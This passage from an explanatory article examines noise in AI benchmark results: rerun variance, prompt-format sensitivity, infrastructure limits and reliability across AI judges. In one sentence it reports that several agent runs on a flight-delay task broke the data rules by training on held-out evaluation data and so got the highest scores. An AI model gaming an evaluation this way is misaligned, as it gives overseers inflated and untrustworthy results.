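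The other reason is that flips in opposite directions cancel. If *F* items flip independently, the total typically changes by only about $\sqrt{F}$ items. Yang and colleagues ran one model twice at temperature 0 on a web development benchmark, and the first-attempt result flipped between runs on 113 of 980 tasks. Independent flips would typically change the total by about 11 tasks, or 1.1 points, and the pass rate changed by 1.6 points, from 18.0% to 16.4%. With a second model, 104 of 820 tasks flipped and the pass rate changed by 3 points, more than independent flips would usually cause.

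The tasks on this benchmark are not independent. Failing a task twice ends the project, so one unlucky failure can keep the model from attempting all the tasks that follow. Yang and colleagues treat all the flips as noise, but in one run of each pair the model got extra feedback before its second attempts. That feedback could have let it reach later tasks, so it may have caused some of the flips.

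A stable average is enough if you only need the overall score, but results on individual tasks can still change from run to run. A list of tasks that one agent solved and another didn't may include many that the first agent would fail on its next run.

### 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model with two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at temperature 0 and at a recommended temperature. They repeated each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts with an average of 31 tool calls each. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points.

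| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. This range tends to widen as an evaluator adds runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, and at that level two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A 2-point improvement based on one run of each version is therefore weak evidence of progress.

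Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six combinations. Four of the six standard deviations were higher, but ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 increased the spread. It also changed what the test measured, because DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to make scores more repeatable may get a much lower score that is no more repeatable.

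Lowering the temperature only delayed when runs diverged. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. Both positions are very early in an attempt thousands of tokens long.

Bjarnason and colleagues also report the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and the share it solves every time (pass^5). DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so 37.4% of tasks had mixed results over the five runs. Devstral-2 on nano-agent solved more tasks and was more consistent, with mixed results on 27.1%.

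### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator runs each of two agents *n* times on the same tasks, and the scores of each agent have a standard deviation *σ* between runs. The gap between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. As with the minimum detectable difference, the true gap *Δ* must be 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Solving for *n* gives

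$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

To detect a gap half as large, the standard error must also be half as large, which takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs of each agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data:

| Standard deviation between runs | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
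| 0.7 points | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points | 51 | 13 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 runs of each agent, or 9,000 attempts in total on 500 tasks. Detecting a 1-point gap takes 36 runs of each, or 36,000 attempts. The smallest run counts in the table are optimistic because the formula assumes the standard deviation is already known, and one or two runs are too few to establish it.

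More runs do not reduce item-sampling noise, so a gap that is certain on these 500 tasks might still disappear on new ones.

### Why single function calls are more repeatable

Chen and colleagues found far less run noise. They tested three hosted models on 150 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model must turn a request into calls to the right functions with the right arguments. Each model answered every item ten times at temperature 0. One model's results changed between pass and fail on one item (0.7%), another's on three (2.0%) and the third's on four (2.7%).

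The table compares these results with two of the SWE-bench configurations, both at their recommended temperatures. The flip rates come from applying the formulas above to the published figures. For SWE-bench Verified, pass@5 and pass^5 give only a range for the flip rate.

| Test and model | Flip rate between two runs | Correlation between runs | Standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 0.997 | 0.2 points |
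| Function calls, Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0.966 | 0.7 points |
| Function calls, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 0.961 | 0.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 11–16% | 0.65–0.77 | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 15–22% | 0.50–0.67 | 1.5 points |

The standard deviations understate the contrast, because SWE-bench Verified has more than three times as many items to average over. The likely cause is task length. A function call is short, and the grader checks only the functions and arguments, so different wording before the call often doesn't affect the score. In a software task, each command changes what the agent sees next, and whether the final program passes its tests depends on the whole sequence. Temperature doesn't explain the contrast, since the SWE-bench scores varied just as much at temperature 0.

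Chen and colleagues conclude that for function calls, evaluators should spend their budget on changing the prompts, checking the graders or adding items rather than on more reruns. They report that harmless prompt changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns. But they measured variation from prompt changes by the standard deviation of differences on single items, and variation from reruns by the standard deviation of differences in the whole score. Averaging over 150 items makes the standard deviation for reruns about 12 times smaller. When both are measured on single items, prompt changes caused roughly 1 to 5 times as much variation as reruns. Prompt changes still had a larger effect for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the two effects were about equal for Llama 3.3 70B.

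### One task, 584 runs

A company choosing a coding agent may care about one kind of job rather than the average over 500 jobs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored each program on a million flights the agents never saw, using the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a delayed flight above one that left on time. They did 584 runs, 312 of which tested six pairings of agent and model, 52 times each.

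The median standard deviation of scores within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores.

When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model by three runs each, the pairing with the lower long-run average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They also calculated how many runs the observed gaps would require:

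| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst of three agents on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst of three agents on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The two comparisons between agents use the widest gaps in the data. Luck has probably exaggerated those gaps, so detecting the true differences may take even more runs. The difference between the models was clear after about 50 runs with each of three agents, at 7.1 standard errors. Even so, comparing one run of each model would have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

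These numbers are larger than those for SWE-bench Verified partly because there is only one task, so good luck on one task can't offset bad luck on another. Getting a better program by picking from several attempts takes far fewer runs than establishing which agent is better on average. Keeping the best of three attempts, chosen on the evaluation data after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median AUC by 0.0081.

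### Memory, time limits and other infrastructure

Agents run programs inside containers, isolated environments with a limited share of a machine's memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits. The strictest limit stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

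With strict limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits reduced this to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits reduced errors by only another 1.6 percentage points, to 0.5%, but raised the score by almost 4 points. The agent could then use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. In total, the score rose by 6 points between the strictest setting and no limits.

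More runs don't remove this error if every run has the same limits. Testing all models under the same limits makes the comparison fairer, but the limits can still favour one model's habits. On a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others write the mathematics themselves and are unaffected.

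The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed, but did not measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. It recommends running tests at different times on several days, and being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb based mainly on one benchmark.

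Terminal-Bench has since changed its tasks. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently, and nine depended on outside software or data that had changed after release. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set limits generous enough not to affect the results, including an eight-hour time limit for every task. Frontier models now rarely time out, though Sonnet 5 still sometimes did.

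### Noise during training

Developers also use benchmarks to choose training data. They train a small model on each candidate dataset, then train a large model on the dataset whose small model scored best. This works only if large models trained on the same datasets would rank in the same order.

The most direct way to measure training noise is to train the same model several times with different seeds, but this takes a lot of compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested a measure that needs only one training run. This measure, checkpoint noise, is the standard deviation of a benchmark score over the run's last few checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, divided by the mean score. They compared it with the noise among ten models that differed only in their random starting values and among ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Across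 benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting values and 86% of the variation in noise from data order, so it is a good substitute for both.

For the signal, they took the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, also divided by the mean. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

$$SNR = \frac{(\max_j m_j - \min_j m_j)/\bar{m}}{s_{checkpoints}/\bar{m}_{checkpoints}}$$

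where $m_j$ is the final score of model *j*, $\bar{m}$ is the mean of those scores, and $s_{checkpoints}$ and $\bar{m}_{checkpoints}$ are the standard deviation and mean over the last checkpoints of one run.

To test the ratio, Heineman and colleagues used DataDecide, an existing collection of models trained on 25 datasets at several sizes. For each benchmark, they counted how many pairs of datasets ranked in the same order when used to train small models (60 to 750 million parameters) as when used to train one-billion-parameter models. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in this agreement across benchmarks (R² = 0.626), while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. HellaSwag, for instance, has little noise, but the models' scores on it are also close together.

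The ratio's signal depends on only the two most extreme models. If scores are still rising over the last checkpoints, the ratio also counts part of that improvement as noise. The small and large models answer the same items, so a ranking that holds at the larger size might not hold on new items.

Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints, for both small and large models, raised the agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of 30 benchmarks. Changing the scoring helped much more. Heineman and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail results with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8, and agreement between models of 150 million and one billion parameters from 68% to 95%. Small models fail most of these problems, but the probabilities show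 which models are closer to solving them.

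## Changing the wording and format of the prompt

Rerunning a benchmark normally repeats the same prompts. But the evaluator could have labelled the answer options 1 to 4 instead of A to D, separated them with line breaks instead of commas, or worded the instructions differently. None of these choices changes which answer is correct. If they change which model scores higher, a result from one format is weak evidence of which model is better in general.

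### Spread and rank stability

To measure this effect, an evaluator gives the same models the same items in several formats. The formats can differ in the separators between parts of the prompt, the labels or order of the answer options, the instructions, or the worked examples before the question. The evaluator then calculates the spread, which is the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores across formats, and the rank correlation between formats, which is a form of test-retest reliability.

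In this invented example, three models take the same test in three formats:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Model B | 76% | 66% | 78% |
| Model C | 70% | 60% | 69% |

Format 2 lowers every model's score by 10 points, so the ranking stays the same and Kendall's tau between formats 1 and 2 is 1. Format 3 changes the scores by only 1 to 6 points, but it lowers A's score and raises B's, so A and B swap places. With one of the three pairs reversed, tau falls to 0.33. A model's spread therefore does not show whether the ranking is stable.

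For two particular models, it is more useful to measure how much the gap between them changes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, call this the wording spread of a pair:

$$S_{ab} = \max_w D_{ab}(w) - \min_w D_{ab}(w)$$

Here $D_{ab}(w)$ is the accuracy of model *a* minus that of model *b* under wording *w*. For models A and B, the wording spread is 0 across formats 1 and 2, but 8 points across all three formats. Testing each format also takes a new run, so some of any measured spread may be noise between runs.

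### Early findings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate equivalent prompt formats by changing only separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, two small Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification tasks. In their best-known result, Llama 2 13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between equivalent formats. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

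Typical effects were much smaller, with a median spread of 7.5 points across ten formats per task. But Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing 20 formats instead of 10 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

Changing the format also reversed which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Ordinary error bars do not account for this kind of systematic error.

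In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the wording of instructions instead. They tested 16 open models, including versions of Flan-T5, Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon, and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5. Kendall's W for the rankings from different paraphrases ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. In instructions that asked for a word that "excludes" a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" on average lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Each paraphrase was tested on only 100 items, so models with similar scores could swap places when a few answers changed.

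Small changes can also alter leaderboard rankings. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 open models from the Llama 2, Yi, Mistral and Phi families on MMLU and found that such changes moved models by up to eight places. In the most extreme test, they put every correct answer in position A. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 42% to 66%, moving it from last place to first. With every correct answer in position D, it scored 23% and was last again.

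No real test arranges its answers this way, but the results show that the models strongly prefer certain positions or letters. In a more realistic experiment on three subjects, shuffling the options moved Yi-6B from third place to ninth. Luck probably contributed, because the models scored only 24% to 45% after the shuffle and blind guessing scores 25%. Minor changes to the instructions, such as leaving out the subject's name, barely affected the ranking.

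### Answer extraction as a cause

These studies scored responses with fixed rules, such as checking for an exact match or choosing the option with the highest probability under the model, and the choice of rule affected the results. Sclar and colleagues found that a single formatting change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the response had to begin with the expected answer, but in only 11% when they compared the probabilities of the options.

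Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the reported sensitivity comes from such rules. One common rule counts the words a response shares with the reference answer, so it gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference is "50 years". They tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Where possible, they scored the models both with fixed rules and with an AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether each response matched the reference answer.

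On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the fixed rule ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings were also more consistent with the judge. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between rankings from different templates.

| Benchmark | Fixed rule, four open models | AI judge, same four models | AI judge, all seven models |
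|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A lenient judge is unlikely to explain the result, because the judge's verdicts closely matched those of three people who checked 3,600 responses. An AI judge isn't always necessary. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the fixed rules recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

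The multiple-choice results don't isolate the effect of grading, because the fixed rule used the probabilities of the options while the judge read what the model wrote. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed only the point at which they read the answer. On questions about graphs (networks of connected points), taking the most probable letter after an added "ANSWER:" line instead of at the start of the response cut the median wording spread of a pair from 25 points to 5. The change made almost no difference on questions about molecules and written music.

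Better scoring also leaves some sensitivity unexplained. On GPQA Diamond, the rankings of the four open models still correlated at only 0.50. The correlation for all seven models was higher, at 0.90, probably because that group has a wider range of ability. When people checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under 12 templates, the template changed whether the answer was right on 48% of the questions, although many of these changes cancel out in the total score.

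An error caused entirely by the scoring rule still affects any leaderboard that uses the rule. Readers comparing published scores therefore can't ignore it, although a developer who only wants to know whether the model itself is erratic can.

### Newer models and other kinds of test

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open Llama and Qwen models. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The 63% includes cases where only two models with similar scores swapped places, so the rank correlations are more informative.

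Typos, split words and similar changes lowered the open models' scores by similar amounts. The most harmful of these changes lowered them by 7 to 9 points. When the prompts contained no worked examples, rankings after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation correlated with the original rankings at 0.87 to 0.91. Padding the prompt with extra characters lowered some open models' scores by 5 points and others' by as many as 22. Rankings after padding with quotation marks or line breaks correlated with the originals at only 0.63 to 0.67.

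Paraphrases had little effect on most models. In the worst case, they lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and those of the open models by at most 1.2, but GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, dropped 5.7 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so the questions may have been clearer than if a person had reworded them.

Format still matters in multiple-choice questions about images. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of such questions in 48 formats, which combined four kinds of option label, four punctuation styles and three separators (*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, 2025). They also rotated the options to cancel out any preference for a position. On one set, changing the format moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-last to first, a difference of nearly 50 points.

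Accuracy varied between formats partly because of how text is divided into tokens. Some models receive "(A" as a single token, so the prompt never contains the separate token "A" that they are supposed to output. Accuracy often fell in formats where this happened. Gemma 3 always receives the letter as its own token, and its accuracy varied least.

Larger models' scores did not always vary less across formats, but the ranking of two models sometimes stayed the same in every format. On one of the image tests, GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% and GPT-5.2-nano from 57.2% to 61.4%, so mini scored higher in all 48 formats. Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged only 3 points more than the 7B version and scored lower than it in seven formats.

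Changing the prompt also affects the scores of embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. These models produce no written answer, so answer extraction cannot explain the effect. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models on 11 tasks from the MTEB benchmark, with about 40 prompts per task. MTEB's software lets developers set their own prompts. One model, bge-large, rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst. Most of the models' published scores were above the median across prompts, which can happen without any intent to mislead if developers report the prompt that worked best.

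Tools can make comparisons even more sensitive to wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open models questions about molecules, along with a program that could compute the answers. When a model called the program, it was right at least 97% of the time, so accuracy depended mainly on how often the model called it, which varied with the wording for several models. The median wording spread of a pair was 17 points, compared with 2 points when the prompt already contained the program's result. Run noise explains little of this, since repeating some of the multiple-choice tests changed no pair's wording spread by more than 1.9 points.

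With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs of models reversed order on the molecule questions, meaning that each model led by more than 5 points under at least one wording. No pair did so without tools. The reversals were partly due to the scaffold. When three of the models were also tested with their built-in format for tool calls, they called the program under every wording, which removed the extra sensitivity to wording.

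### Fixed, averaged and best formats

Evaluators have three main ways to deal with prompt sensitivity, and each answers a different question:

| Method | Question it answers | Formats needed |
|---|---|---|
| One standard format | Which model does better with this prompt? | One |
| Average over a sample of formats | Which model does better with a typical prompt? | One or two for large gaps, 10 to 20 or more for small ones |
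| Best format for each model | Which model does better once a developer has tuned its prompt? | As many as a developer would try, plus new items for the final test |

A standard format takes little effort and keeps results comparable over time. For example, *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) bases its multiple-choice prompts on those in Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, but notes that other prompts could change the ranks. Giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison. Sclar and colleagues found that formats that suit one model often don't suit another. A single format is enough if the model will always be used with that prompt, or if the gap between models is much larger than any plausible effect of format.

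Averaging suits general claims about which model is better. The number of formats it takes follows from the same formula as the number of items:

$$k = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the gap between two models across formats, and *Δ* is the true gap to be detected. In the judged ARC-Challenge results of Hua and colleagues, Ministral averaged 83.5% and Llama 3.1 82.6%, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.0 points across templates. If templates affect the two models independently, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and a single template would put the models in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 20 templates. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were more than 4 points apart and varied less, so one template would be enough.

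These numbers depend on good answer extraction. With the 28-point standard deviation that the fixed rule produced for Gemma 2, detecting even a 5-point gap would take nearly 250 templates, so correcting the scoring first would take much less work. Adding formats, like adding runs, doesn't reduce item-sampling noise.

Averaging over many wordings doesn't require testing every item with every wording. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each item a randomly chosen paraphrase, so that one pass through the test covered many wordings, and repeated this 20 times. Using the same paraphrase for both models on each item would preserve the benefits of a paired comparison. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents a method for estimating the whole distribution of a model's scores over more than 100 templates from a limited number of responses, including its scores on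 the least favourable prompts.

The average still depends on which formats are in the pool. A pool of neat paraphrases represents different users than a pool that includes typos, and a model that does well on the first may do badly on the second.

Comparing models by their best formats makes sense for a company that will build a product around one carefully tuned prompt. A model's best score can be far above its average. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest best-prompt score, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across paraphrases.

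The winner's curse also affects the choice of a best prompt. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 prompts with each of three small open models on five random subsets of GSM8K and MMLU. Even with 200 items per subset, no prompt came first on more than three of the five subsets. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, each subset had a different winner. An evaluator should therefore choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another. Each model should also get the same number of candidate prompts, because a developer who tries 40 prompts will usually get a higher top score than one who tries five.

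## Dividing the error among questions, prompts, graders and runs

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates the error from each source in one experiment and then predicts the reliability of other test designs. An evaluator with a limited budget can use these predictions to decide whether to buy new questions, try other prompts or add a second judge, which measuring one source of error at a time doesn't show. Examiners have long used the theory for language tests in which several raters mark people's work. When researchers apply it to benchmarks, AI models take the place of the people, and the raters are usually AI judges.

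### Splitting a score into effects

The theory treats each score as an overall average *μ* plus a series of effects:

$$X = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_p + \nu_j + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mp} + \nu_{mj} + \varepsilon$$

The letters *m*, *i*, *p* and *j* stand for model, item, prompt and judge. The judge effect $\nu_j$ is how leniently a judge grades all models. The interaction $\nu_{mj}$ is how much more leniently that judge grades one model than the others. The interaction $\nu_{mi}$ is a model's particular strength or weakness on one item. The last term, *ε*, contains run noise and the remaining interactions. The variance of each effect is called a variance component.

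Estimating the components requires a crossed design, in which every model answers every item under every prompt and every judge grades every response. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) crossed models with judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation questions. Five models answered the questions, and the same five graded all the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Average |
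|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Gemini, GPT and Claude each come first under at least one judge. Qwen ties for first when it is the judge but is last on average. The tie is weak evidence of favouritism because Qwen gives all five models nearly the same score.

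The models' averages have a variance of 0.500, part of which comes from disagreement between judges about particular models. Subtracting each model's average and each judge's average from the scores in the table leaves this disagreement, which has a variance of 0.326. Averaging over five judges divides this variance by five, to 0.065, so the model component is 0.500 − 0.065 = 0.435. The same calculation for the judges' averages gives a judge component of 0.339. The scores in the table are already averages over questions, so the 0.326 also includes a little error from questions and runs.

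### Error in rankings and error in absolute scores

A strict judge who grades every model lowers all the scores but leaves their order unchanged. Relative error therefore includes only the effects that favour some models over others:

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_{mj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_i n_p n_j n_r}$$

Here $n_i$, $n_p$, $n_j$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of items, prompts, judges and runs. Absolute error adds the effects that shift every score:

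$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \sigma_\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j}$$

Absolute error matters when someone compares a score with a fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of unsafe responses, or with a score from a paper that used a different judge. Each kind of error has its own reliability coefficient:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

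The generalizability coefficient $E\rho^2$ measures the reliability of a ranking, and the dependability coefficient *Φ* measures the reliability of the scores. In the MT-Bench table, a single judge yields $E\rho^2$ = 0.435/(0.435 + 0.326) = 0.57 and *Φ* = 0.435/(0.435 + 0.326 + 0.339) = 0.40. Averaging over five judges raises these to 0.87 and 0.77.

Agreement between reruns can be far higher than either coefficient. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated three language models grading 120 messages by language learners under four prompts. When one grader graded the messages again under the same prompt, its scores agreed at 0.91 to 0.94. But when differences between graders and prompts counted as error, the reliability of a single grading was 0.74 for ranking the messages and 0.67 for their absolute scores.

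### Comparing designs at equal cost

In this invented example, a pilot study with scores from 0 to 100 gives the following variance components:

- Models: 25
- Model-by-item: 900
- Model-by-prompt: 4
- Model-by-judge: 9
- Run: 900

The current test has 300 items, one prompt, one judge and one run. The evaluator can afford 600 graded responses instead of 300. Each grading uses a new response, so every way of adding the other 300 costs the same.

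| Design | Item error | Prompt error | Judge error | Run error | Total | Reliability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current test | 3.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 19.0 | 0.57 |
| 600 items | 1.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 0.61 |
| 300 items, two runs | 3.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 17.5 | 0.59 |
| 200 items, two more prompts | 4.5 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 16.3 | 0.60 |
| 300 items, a second judge | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 13.0 | 0.66 |

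The judge component is only a hundredth of the item component, but the test divides the item component by 300 and the judge component by one. Adding a second judge would therefore reduce the error most. With one prompt and one judge, even unlimited items would leave an error of 13 (4 from the prompt and 9 from the judge), the same as 300 items with two judges.

A second judge could also regrade the 300 existing responses. The run error would stay at 3.0 and the reliability would be 0.63, but the evaluator would not have to pay for new responses, which are expensive for long agent tasks.

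In the final test, it is often better not to cross every item with every prompt and judge. Suppose the evaluator instead uses 600 items and rotates through three prompts and two judges, so that each item gets one prompt and one judge, the same for every model. The total error falls to 8.8 and the reliability rises to 0.74, still with 600 graded responses per model.

Zhu and colleagues tested a similar rotation of judges by repeatedly sampling their MT-Bench data, with five gradings per question. When one judge did all the grading, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51.3% of samples. This fell to 27.2% when all five judges graded the same response, and to 20.0% when each judge graded a different response. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, the figure was 20% with one judge and zero with all five, whether they graded the same response or different ones.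 These tests treated the full panel's average as the correct answer, so they can't reveal a bias that all five judges share.

### A limit that more items cannot raise

If one judge grades every response, adding items removes all the relative error except the model-by-judge component. With a single fixed prompt treated as part of the system being tested, the reliability therefore approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mj}^2}$$

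Anand measured this ceiling with about 350,000 gradings on a scale from 0 to 5. The main panel had 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), and nine judges graded each response three times. Three of the judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of another judge accessed through a different provider. The other six judges, all current models, are closer to a panel that an evaluator would choose.

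| Items from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Items selected by Anand | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three gradings by each judge. A reliability of 0.8 is a conventional target. Dropping the three unusual judges made a large difference, so a reliability figure means little unless the evaluator names the judges it covers. MT-Bench's ceiling with the six judges is just under 0.8, but its interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data do not rule out one good judge reaching the target.

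The number of items needed grows very quickly as reliability nears its ceiling. When Anand used MT-Bench's own grading instructions, a reliability of 0.75 took two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77. A reliability of 0.78 took three judges, or one judge with 209 items, and one judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items.

Changing the grading method can raise the ceiling at no extra cost per grading. On matched data, replacing Anand's general rubric with MT-Bench's instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When judges instead chose the better of two responses, the ceiling was 0.986. That experiment had only 11 systems, but the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling for single-response grading with the nine-judge panel.

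The ceiling also limits how small a gap a test can detect. With 30 items, one judge and one run, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the item set, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Unlimited items would reduce the required difference only to 0.40 to 1.09 points. A true gap must be about 43% larger than these values for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

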